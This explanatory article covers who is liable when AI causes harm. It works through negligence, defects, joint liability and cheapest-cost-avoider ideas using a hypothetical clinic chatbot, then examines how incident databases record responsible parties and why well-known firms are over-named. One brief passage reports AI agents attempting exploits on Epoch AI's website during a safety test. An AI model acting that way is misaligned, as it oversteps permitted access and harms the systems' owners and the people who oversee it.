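# Who is held responsible when AI causes harm: developers, integrators, deployers and users

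## The parties in the chain and the ways the law divides blame

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the injured person usually turns to tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully caused an injury. Working out whom to claim against is hard because most AI products involve several parties. One firm trains a model, another builds it into a product, a third puts the product to use, and a person types into it. Researchers call this sequence the AI value chain. The AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the claim must be against a person or an organisation. Journalists, database editors, jurors, judges and legislators often disagree about which one is responsible.

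### One wrong answer in a clinic

In a hypothetical case, a patient has a prescription for methotrexate, which arthritis patients like her take once a week and which can cause severe harm if taken daily. While using the booking chatbot on her clinic's website to move an appointment, she asks how often to take her tablets. The chatbot answers that she should take them every day. She does so for nine days and ends up in intensive care, with losses of $1 million.

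The company that trained the underlying model had never heard of the clinic, but it had seen the model confidently state wrong doses in tests before release. It could have trained the model to refuse questions about doses, or cut off customers who used it for medical advice without supervision.

A small software firm had bought access to the model and turned it into a booking assistant for medical practices. The firm wrote the standing instructions, telling the model to help patients with whatever they asked. It could have added a filter that passed any question about medicines to a nurse. It knew who its customers were and could guess what patients would type, but it had not seen the test results.

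The clinic chose and deployed the assistant, and it held the transcripts. Two weeks earlier, a receptionist had noticed an odd reply about antibiotics and told nobody. The clinic could not retrain the model, but it could have turned the chatbot off in a minute. The patient was holding the box, which was labelled "once weekly", but she could see nothing of the system behind the chat window.

The party that knows about a risk is often not the one that can control it, as in this case. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe developers who know a model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, intermediaries with less technical skill who adapt it, and customers who understand their own use but not the weaknesses. Confidentiality prevents some of that knowledge from being shared down the chain. Some risks also arise only when components are combined.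 Here, a model that was tolerable for general conversation became dangerous when combined with instructions that were harmless for questions about opening hours.

### Four roles, and firms that hold several

The company that trained the model is the *developer*, a term that also covers organisations that build the core AI system. The software firm is the *integrator*, which builds someone else's model into its own product, often adding instructions, tools or further training. The clinic is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as an employer, an airline or a police force might. The patient is the *user*, who operates the system or gives it instructions. Here the user is also the victim, but in other cases the victim never used the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

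Writers do not agree on these labels. Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the deployer and would call the clinic a user. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" where others use "developer".

One company often fills more than one role. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. OpenAI trains the models, builds the product and runs the service, so there is no separate integrator. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the same organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of the 962 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

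Roles can also shift when somebody alters the model. Suppose the software firm had fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on a smaller set of data, in this case old clinic correspondence. The firm would then have made part of the system the patient dealt with, and would look much more like a developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider.

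When someone downstream modifies a system, everyone upstream can also argue that the modification caused the harm. Richards and colleagues describe a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson answered that customers had been able to tailor the model to their own practice. That may be true and relevant, but an outsider can check it only by finding out what the customer changed and whether the change produced the errors.

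### Negligence, defects and causes

Most American tort law is state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Its most familiar form is negligence, liability for failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a guide written for the US Congress, the injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Employers are generally liable for what employees do carelessly in the course of their work, so the clinic would also be liable for its receptionist's carelessness.

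Under Judge Learned Hand's test for reasonable care, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If a medicines filter costs the software firm $5,000, and without it there is a 1% chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $10,000 and the firm should have installed the filter. Courts rarely have such figures, so they compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

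Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm it caused, even if it took care. Its main use here is in products liability, which holds a manufacturer or seller liable for injuries its product causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) traces the growth of products liability to the 1960s, when the adoption of strict liability made such claims much easier to win; from the 1980s, many states passed laws that limited recovery. Even under strict liability, the patient would have to show that a commercial seller sold her or the clinic a product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused her injury.

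American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** one item departs from its intended design. The clinic's copy of the assistant might have gone out with its medicines filter missing because of a faulty installation file.
- **Design defect:** every copy is built in a way that is needlessly dangerous. The software firm might have let all its chatbots answer drug questions when handing them to a nurse was practical.
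- **Warning defect:** the seller failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. The chat window might have carried no notice that its replies were not medical advice.

Software copies are normally identical, so defects in design and warnings matter most for AI. For both, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning was available. That brings the inquiry close to negligence again, so strict liability for AI may be less strict than it sounds. Lawyers also dispute whether a chatbot is a "product". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

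A products claim can reach every seller in the chain, but the liability of a firm that supplies only a component is more limited. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that such a supplier is liable only if the component is itself defective, if the integration makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. A brake pad remains a distinct part after it is installed in a car, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a fine-tuned model stays separate in the same way. They expect long and costly litigation over which party's changes produced which behaviour. Their point is weaker for the clinic as first described, because the software firm only wrote instructions, and an expert could rerun the patient's question with and without them.

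Under either kind of liability, the patient must prove that the breach or defect was both a "but-for" cause and a *proximate* cause of the injury. A but-for cause is one without which the injury would not have happened. A proximate cause is one close enough to the injury for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Courts usually decide proximate cause by asking whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

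*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for dividing liability when AI agents cause harm, explains why this test is hard to apply. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict how an agent will carry out a loose instruction. Wang and colleagues add that the law has generally been reluctant to hold makers of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them. For example, telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

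I would be easy to take this too far.

 

A firm that sells chatbots to clinics can foresee that patients will ask about medicines and that some answers will be wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that particular reply. In this general sense the harm was foreseeable, more clearly to the integrator and the clinic than to a developer with thousands of unrelated customers. *Acting with AI* accepts that such general foresight can establish a duty of care, but leaves open how much of the fault belongs to each party.

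Liability depends partly on what the user did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a developer may not be liable for harm if the user deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards, but that it should be treated as having known about any danger identified in its own logs or risk assessments. The patient asked an ordinary question and bypassed no safeguards, and the developer's test results would count against it.

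### Sharing the bill when one party cannot pay

Under comparative fault, a jury that finds several parties at fault can divide the blame among them by percentage. The victim's own share comes off the award, so if the jury put 10% on the patient for ignoring the label, she could recover at most $900,000. Some states limit recovery further. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under contributory negligence, any fault on the victim's side bars recovery, while a common compromise bars it only once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

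Suppose instead that the jury finds the patient blameless and puts 60% of the blame on the integrator, 30% on the clinic and 10% on the developer. The integrator is insolvent and has no insurance, so it cannot pay its $600,000 share of the $1 million in damages. A defendant that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called *judgment-proof*.

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The patient collects $300,000 from the clinic and $100,000 from the developer, and bears the integrator's unpaid share herself. Under *joint and several liability*, she may collect the whole loss from any responsible party. She would probably choose the developer, which has the most money, and leave it to seek *recourse*, a claim against the others for their shares. The developer can claim $300,000 from the clinic, but its claim against the integrator is worthless. If the law leaves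 the integrator's share with whoever paid the patient, the developer bears $700,000 of the loss despite being only 10% at fault.

Many American rules avoid that result by dividing a missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court treated the insolvent parties as if they had never taken part, so the solvent parties' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By the same method, the clinic's 30% and the developer's 10% become 75% and 25%.

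| Rule | Patient collects | Clinic finally pays | Developer finally pays | Patient's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, developer pays first and keeps the gap | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, gap spread by fault | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several only for a party at 51% or more | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |

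The last row is a compromise that some states use. It doesn't help the patient in this case, because the only party above the threshold has no money. A threshold can also make a small additional share of fault decide whether a party owes all the damages. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares together, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold, and made it liable for all the damages.

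### Cause, blame and prevention

Who caused a harm, who gets blamed for it and who could have prevented it are separate questions, though people arguing about AI often confuse them. In the clinic case, all four parties helped cause the harm. The developer might well get the blame if it is the only one newspaper readers have heard of. The software firm probably had the best chance of preventing the harm.

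Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to divide fault for invented AI accidents among the victim, the user, the company behind the system and, at first, the system itself. Participants also judged whether each human or corporate party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to do so. These judgments partly predicted how the parties ranked by fault, but were much less useful for predicting their exact shares. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, one with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault as one with less in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when two parties had identical profiles, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

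About 36% of the participants whose answers passed the attention checks put some fault on the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again on the same facts. In 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Rescaling the remaining shares to total 100% accounts for much of this, but in 26 allocations the shift was larger than rescaling would produce. One participant had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. Participants read one-paragraph stories on their own, without lawyers or deliberation, so real juries may behave differently.

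The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the prevention question its standard form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He took the main purpose of accident law to be reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explain that if everyone could bargain freely beforehand, that party would take the precaution anyway. The patient and the developer never meet, so a court has to approximate the result of that bargain. For any AI harm, then, one can ask who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, regardless of whom the press blames or how contracts assign liability.

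In the clinic example, the integrator may be the cheapest cost avoider, even though the patient could easily have read the label. Among thousands of patients, some will always trust the chatbot over the label, and the integrator can protect all of them by writing one filter. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, praises the idea of the cheapest cost avoider as a starting point but faults Calabresi for condemning negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. Applying the idea here likewise requires finding out what the filter would actually cost.

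Schäfer and Schönenberger also limit the idea to accidents that one party can prevent alone by taking care. Where several parties can each reduce the danger, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on safety. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes weighing both each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. In the clinic case, these two criteria point to different firms, because the integrator could have installed the filter but is the one that cannot pay.

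## How the AI Incident Database records who was responsible

Working out which party could have prevented a harm most cheaply requires a record of what each party did. Aviation has such records because specialist teams investigate crashes and publish their findings. Nobody does this for AI in general. The nearest substitute is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its founders modeled it on the aviation databases, but its editors have no investigators and rely on public information, mostly news articles.

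### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can submit a report, such as an article, a court filing or a company's statement, through a form on the website. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes the report, which is evidence, from the entry, which is the editors' own short account of the event. Ten articles about one crash therefore produce one entry with ten reports, and editors normally add a lawsuit filed a year later to the same entry.

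An event qualifies for the database if it is specific, it harmed or nearly harmed somebody, and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The last condition is the but-for test from tort law. Editors apply it to the system as a whole, not to each company separately, so a developer can be recorded as having built the system even if it could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

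The editor writes a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, then fills in the parties:

- **Alleged developer:** whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced the implicated AI technology".
- **Alleged deployer:** whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used the system" in the event.
- **Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties:** the people, groups or institutions that suffered the harm or narrowly escaped it.

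A fourth field records the product or type of system, such as ChatGPT or "chatbots". The editors use the word "alleged" because they record what sources claim or establish and make no finding of legal liability. If a source does not identify a system's maker, Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess it from the style of the output or from which product is most popular.

Someone may know the details that an entry leaves out. One recent entry, Incident 1828, concerns AI agents that attempted exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI during a test by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm. The AI Incident Database reproduces a report from Epoch AI, which left out the names of the models and their developers because it had not verified them itself. Trajectory Labs had told Epoch AI that the models were publicly available frontier models.

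The AI Incident Database names only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous submitters together. What the editors choose to research strongly affects what the database contains. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026 and warned that clusters among them partly reflect what he had researched in those months. Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, appears in 13 of the 148 titles because reports of fake election videos there had led him to search the local press and work backwards. In the previous three months, when the database gained 109 entries, he had run similar searches through Balkan news and fact-checking sites.

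By mid-November 2026, the database's incident numbers had passed 1,800. The archive has grown since 2025, but that growth doesn't reliably show whether AI harms became more common, because many of the new entries describe older events.

### An arrest and a cloned voice

Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail for a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Louisiana police had used a false facial recognition match to obtain the warrant. The AI Incident Database records the case as Incident 440, *Louisiana Police Wrongfully Arrested Black Man Using False Face Match*. It lists two facial recognition companies, MorphoTrak and Clearview AI, as the alleged developers, the Baton Rouge Police Department as the alleged deployer, and Reid and "Black people in Louisiana" as the harmed parties.

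The fields fit this case fairly well, since one set of firms built the software and a separate organisation used it. But they list two developers for a single false match without identifying whose software produced it. They also have no place for the step between the match and the arrest, when somebody decided that the match was good enough to support a warrant. That person may have been best placed to prevent the harm, for instance by checking where Reid had been on the day of the theft.

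In Incident 446, an anonymous caller used AI voice synthesis to imitate the son of a couple living in Canada, then posed as the son's lawyer and asked them for money to cover legal fees. Richards and colleagues give it as an example of an incident in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known. The deployer is the caller, who is unidentified, and the tool could have come from any of several companies or from free software.

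Older entries often filled such gaps with tags beginning "Unknown". Since October 2026, Atherton and McGregor have told editors to avoid those tags and to enter a role where the evidence supports one. For the cloned voice, an editor would now put "scammers" under deployer and either leave the developer blank or enter a general class such as makers of voice cloning technology. This makes the entry easier to find, but it also means a researcher who counts "unknown" parties in 2027 will get a lower figure than one who counted in 2025, even if scammers have become no easier to identify.

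### What the fields cannot hold

The clinic case from the previous section is harder to fit into the database's fields. The company that trained the model goes under developer, the clinic under deployer and the patient under harmed parties. The software firm that turned the model into a booking assistant has no field of its own. It "supplied" the technology and arguably "implemented" it, so an editor could enter it as developer, deployer or both. Users have no separate field either. Atherton and McGregor count people who operate a system as deployers, so a hospital that buys a chatbot and a teenager who types into one can both be recorded as deployers.

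The fields also cannot express a degree of fault. Even if a jury divided the blame unequally in the clinic case, the database would list the three names as equals. For Incident 884, an alleged Russian campaign to use AI against candidates in the 2024 US elections, the database lists Russia's military intelligence agency and two named individuals each as both developer and deployer. The tags don't show which of them built anything and which merely approved or paid for it.

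The party fields also don't show how a product changed over time. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. The AI Incident Database lists Cass, the company that operated Tessa, as the developer, and both NEDA and Cass as deployers. NEDA's chief executive told Michigan Public (2023) that Cass had changed the chatbot without the charity's awareness or approval. If that is right, NEDA could not have tested the change, which matters a great deal for deciding who could have prevented the harm. But NEDA could take Tessa down, and it announced that it had done so less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots of a troubling conversation. An editor can mention facts like these in the description, but a researcher who counts names in the party fields will miss them.

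Adding more fields would solve only part of the problem. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some facts about an incident are impossible to establish. A developer may not know how a customer configured its model, and the logs that would show this may be incomplete or gone. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the system. The researchers expect gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report.

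One add-on to the database records uncertainty about the technical causes of failures. Its annotators classify each cause and mark it as known or potential. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with these annotations, out of more than 750 in the database at the time. A similar mark beside each company's name would be useful, but the add-on applies them only to technical causes.

### Two other databases

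Researchers often use two other collections alongside the AI Incident Database. Volunteers contribute the records in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that draws on news articles. The monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, roughly ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database.

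| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the records | Submitters and a few editors | Volunteer contributors | Software that processes news articles |
| Where the responsible party appears | Separate developer and deployer fields | One field, "Operator(s)", in a 2023 comparison | In an AI-generated summary of the event |
| What else it covers | Near harms, with potential harms kept apart as "issues" | Controversies | Hazards |

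The entry for AIAAIC comes from *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023), which compares the fields of several databases. AIAAIC may have changed its columns since then. A single operator field makes it easy to find the organisation that used a system but hard to find the one that built it. For example, Reid's arrest would be listed under the police, so a search for Clearview AI would have to rely on the rest of the record.

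The OECD monitor covers the same arrest, which led to a week in jail. In OECD's *Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest and Jailing* (2023), the AI-generated summary attributes the false identification to police in Louisiana using "facial recognition AI" and names no vendor. The monitor also generates an explanation of why the event counts as an incident, which is that use of the system led directly to a wrongful arrest. That explanation covers whether AI caused harm, not which company or agency was at fault. A search for company names alone would find two developers in the AI Incident Database and none in the OECD summary.

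### What 962 incidents show about the parties

Richards and colleagues made the most thorough study of the responsibility fields. They downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. For every incident, they checked whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same. Two researchers sorted the victims into groups and cross-checked each other's labels. The team then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one "response". They also compared incidents that had drawn a response with similar ones that had not.

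Both parties were known in 71.5% of incidents. They were the same organisation in almost 45% of all incidents and separate parties in about 27%. Only one party was known in about 19%, and neither was known in 9.4%. Of this last group, 80% involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Richards and colleagues note that social media companies contribute to the anonymity by letting people post such material under false names. Those companies appear in neither field when they only carried the fake.

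The results are more troubling for people who never chose to use the system, whom Richards and colleagues call "participants". One example is a job applicant whose application is screened by an employer's AI. In cases involving participants, the developer was often a third party (25%) or impossible to identify (32%). A rejected applicant can usually name the employer but often can't find out whose software screened her application.

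Among incidents where the deployer and the victims were known and separate, 37% involved a government body as the deployer and members of the public as the victims. A third of those concerned police forces. Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Since 2023 the editors have also tagged responses to incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* defines a response as a public official statement by an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the AI system. A good response explains what happened, why it happened and what the company will do about it. Companies with entries in the database may submit a response directly.

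By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 reports, spread over the 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues count only five official responses, but they give the total as 64 in their results ("5 out of the 64") and 163 in their discussion. The second total must be right, because they also state that 97% of tagged responses did not meet the definition, which matches 158 out of 163. With a total of 64, the figure would be 92%. The 64 may be left over from an earlier count.

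One of the five official responses was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. A third was Google's statement after its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

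Other tagged reports contained remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from the companies, which often blamed someone else in the chain. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-written articles under invented bylines, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided them and had assured it that humans wrote them. The remaining reports contained responses from people who had no responsibility for the system. One entry concerns fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Its 21 tagged responses describe what parents, the school, the police and lawmakers did next. The police never recovered the images, but members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such fakes.

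Richards and colleagues conclude from this material that having an identifiable responsible party does not lead to more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with neither party known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. About 4% of the first group had a tagged response, compared with about 15% of the second.

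That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If nobody knows who made or used a deepfake, no known developer or deployer can respond, so every tagged response in that group must come from somebody else. The comparison is therefore between companies' lack of response and the reactions of parents and politicians. The groups are also small, with about 16 incidents in one and 14 in the other. The victims in the deepfake cases include schoolgirls, whose treatment would probably have caused an outcry even if the culprit had been known. Richards and colleagues think the lack of any legal remedy drove the reaction, which is plausible, but the data cannot separate that from the nature of the harm.

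Two Microsoft incidents also suggest that companies respond better to harmed organisations than to harmed individuals, though two are too few to establish a pattern. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened an official probe within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. A public response is also only one sign of accountability, since a company can compensate the victim in a private settlement without saying anything publicly.

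The evidence is much stronger for the narrower result that companies almost never explained an incident in public on their own initiative, even when everyone knew who they were. The developer's tests and the deployer's logs therefore stay private, which is the main loss for anyone trying to work out who could have prevented a harm. Voluntary explanations will also be harder to track from now on, because Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide defines a response as any concrete action that anyone takes because of an incident, including a court or an insurer. The number of responses could rise sharply without any company becoming more forthcoming.

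### Coding responsibility directly

The editors of the AI Incident Database decline to judge who was at fault. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), Hadan and colleagues made that judgment for 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the AIAAIC repository. They grouped the material by recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis, and identified 13 types of incident across four stages of a system's life. They also classified the causes, the responsible entities, the source that disclosed the incident and the consequences. Their sample includes both confirmed harms and risks that a government was investigating or the public had criticised.

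The responsible entities include developers, malicious individuals, and the companies and government bodies that adopt AI. Hadan and colleagues found that few incidents led to legal action or corrective measures. They traced many incidents to poor decisions by organisations and failures to comply with the law, which fits the clinic case, where the harm could have been prevented without a better model.

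One of their categories is the AI algorithm itself. This can accurately describe what went wrong, but it doesn't identify a party that could have acted differently or could pay. Nguyen and colleagues made their mock jurors reassign the AI's share to a person or a company, whereas a record that assigns responsibility to an algorithm leaves that step to the reader.

Like Richards and colleagues, Hadan and colleagues found that developers and adopting organisations rarely disclose incidents themselves. The two results are weaker evidence together than two independent findings would be, because both databases draw on public reports, which would not include a confidential notice to a regulator or customer. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits or underrepresents failures known only inside an organisation. These gaps probably favour developers in one respect, because a decision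 to release a model despite bad test results may leave no record outside the company, whereas a wrongful arrest leaves a court file that a journalist can read.

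## Why well-known companies are named more often

A few well-known companies appear repeatedly in AI incident records, OpenAI most often. *Brand-visibility bias*, a descriptive label rather than an established term, is the tendency to name a well-known company more often than its part in the harm warrants. A well-known company can also appear often because many people use its products, and published counts rarely separate these two explanations.

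### What the published counts measure

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. It lists OpenAI as the developer with the most incidents, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. These percentages are shares only of incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported. The tracker lists the developer as unknown for almost half of all incidents.

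Suppose the database held 1,000 incidents, 480 of them without a known developer, and ten leading companies accounted for 300. OpenAI's 14% of those 300 would be 42 incidents, or about 4% of the whole database and 8% of the incidents with a known developer.

Even that reading may be wrong. The ten shares must add up to at least 100%, because every incident in the tracker's pool involves at least one of the ten. If OpenAI has 14% and Meta is second with 10%, the other eight must average at least 9.5%, which would leave second and tenth place almost tied. More likely, "unknown" is one of the ten, because older entries often used it as a tag. In the example, 480 unknowns and nine companies with 300 incidents between them would make a pool of 780. OpenAI's 14% would then mean 109 incidents, or 11% of the database and 21% of the incidents with a known developer.

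The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives no newer company figures. It compares language models' classifications of ten incidents with those of two human experts, but it doesn't test whether the tracker names developers correctly. It also shows why weighting the counts by severity would be hard. When the two experts rated how serious the harms were, their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

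More recently, the news site Cybernews examined the AI Incident Database's 346 entries for 2025. According to TechRound (2026), it found ChatGPT in 35 cases and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) draws on the same analysis, so it doesn't provide a separate count. Cybernews also used the same database as MIT.

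ChatGPT's percentage also depends on which cases are included in the total. Its 35 cases are 10% of all 346, but most of the 346 named no tool. At most 172 did, so ChatGPT appeared in at least 20% of those. The 35 cases range from copyright disputes in a German court to reports about users' mental health. Cybernews counted cases in which a product's name came up, regardless of whether its maker caused the harm or could have prevented it.

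### Why a familiar name turns up

The most obvious reason well-known companies are named more often is that more people use their products. CIOL's *Why ChatGPT keeps appearing in AI incident data* attributes ChatGPT's frequent appearance to its mass adoption. More use creates more chances for harm, so this part of the gap between companies reflects a real difference in exposure. ChatGPT appeared about three times as often as Claude in the Cybernews count. If it had more than three times as many users, it had fewer recorded cases per user than Claude.

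Press interest produces bias when a journalist reports a harm because ChatGPT was involved and would have ignored the same harm from an obscure chatbot. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found a large increase in reports related to ChatGPT in 2023, after its release in November 2022. The paper attributes a dip in 2022 to limits in the database's data collection, not to fewer incidents. Use of ChatGPT and curiosity about it grew together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 2023 increase.

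Also, only some products display their maker's name. Richards and colleagues found Big Tech companies in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation was both developer and deployer. Such incidents made up almost 45% of the database, so they account for about 31 of the 35 percentage points. Big Tech appeared in only about 8% of the remaining incidents. Big companies do run many of their own products, which gives them real exposure to such incidents. But someone harmed by a company's own chatbot can also see the company's name on the screen, whereas the patient in the clinic case would have seen only the clinic's.

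This effect can hide famous firms as well as expose them. If the clinic's booking assistant ran on an OpenAI model and nobody said so, the record would undercount OpenAI. The record therefore favours naming consumer brands, and includes their suppliers only when somebody identifies them. Generated media widen the gap because a cloned voice doesn't show which company's system made it. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voice or images.

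People may also write "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot. The AI Incident Database's editors aren't allowed to guess a product from its popularity, but that rule doesn't help when the article they are reading names the wrong one. How often this happens is unknown, but where it does, the result is pure bias, because OpenAI is blamed for another company's product.

The AI Incident Database treats ChatGPT as an entity separate from OpenAI, as its *OpenAI* page shows. It lists ChatGPT as a developer in the case of a Colorado lawyer who cited invented judgments. It also lists ChatGPT as a deployer in the case of a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, although a product can't deploy itself. An incident can be listed under both names, so a researcher who added the totals for "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" would count some incidents twice.

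Editors could add more bias by searching for famous products, because they would then find more incidents involving those products. The searches for Balkan election videos described earlier led editors to find more incidents from that region, but there is no comparable evidence of editors searching by brand.

Plaintiffs have a different reason to name large firms, because large firms can pay damages. The patient in the clinic case would probably pursue the developer for that reason. Choices like hers are sensible, but they bias the results when someone counts lawsuits, or the news reports that follow them, as evidence of who caused the harm.

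### Most incidents, lowest rate

Dividing by the number of users removes some of the distortion. The three firms in this table are invented, and each runs its own chatbot:

| Firm | Incidents in a year | Users | Incidents per million users | Incidents it could have prevented cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 800 million | 0.05 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 50 million | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 million | 0.8 | 0 |

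Firm A would dominate any list of names because it has ten times as many incidents as Firm C, even though its incident rate is one-sixteenth of Firm C's.

The rate still doesn't show who was at fault. Firm C might sell a chatbot to people recovering from addiction, who face more danger than people asking Firm A's chatbot for recipes. All four of Firm C's incidents might have involved users who deliberately bypassed good safeguards. Firm A might have known from its own tests about a fault that caused 30 of its 40 incidents and declined to spend a day fixing it. The last column of the table therefore ranks the firms in the opposite order to the rate. No public database has such a column, because it would depend on private test results and logs.

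The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because one person may open a chatbot twice a year while another talks to it for five hours a day. Hours of use would be a better measure, and hours spent on risky subjects better still, but an outsider would struggle to obtain either.

### Crashes that carmakers hear about

US reporting on driver assistance has the same difficulty, but it is better documented. A "Level 2" system controls a car's steering and speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required carmakers to report certain crashes if such a system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before. Under the current rules, these are crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit.

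Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 3,763 Tesla crashes in the files, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla reported 826 crashes in the first six months of 2026, up from 476 in the same period of 2025.

Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to contact it. Some customers never do, and others don't mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Of the first 392 crashes, reported by May 2022, carmakers learned of 258 through data from the car and 139 through complaints or claims, according to CarExpert's *Tesla accounts for most US driver-assist crashes, but there's a caveat*. Some crashes had more than one source.

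Suppose two makers sell identical cars, and each has 100 reportable crashes. One maker learns of 95 because its cars transmit data, while the other relies on phone calls and learns of 20. The first maker would account for 83% of the reports, even though its cars are no more dangerous.

NHTSA also doesn't require makers to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. When it published the first figures in 2022, NHTSA cautioned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". It says in its current guidance that the counts aren't adjusted for distance or fleet size.

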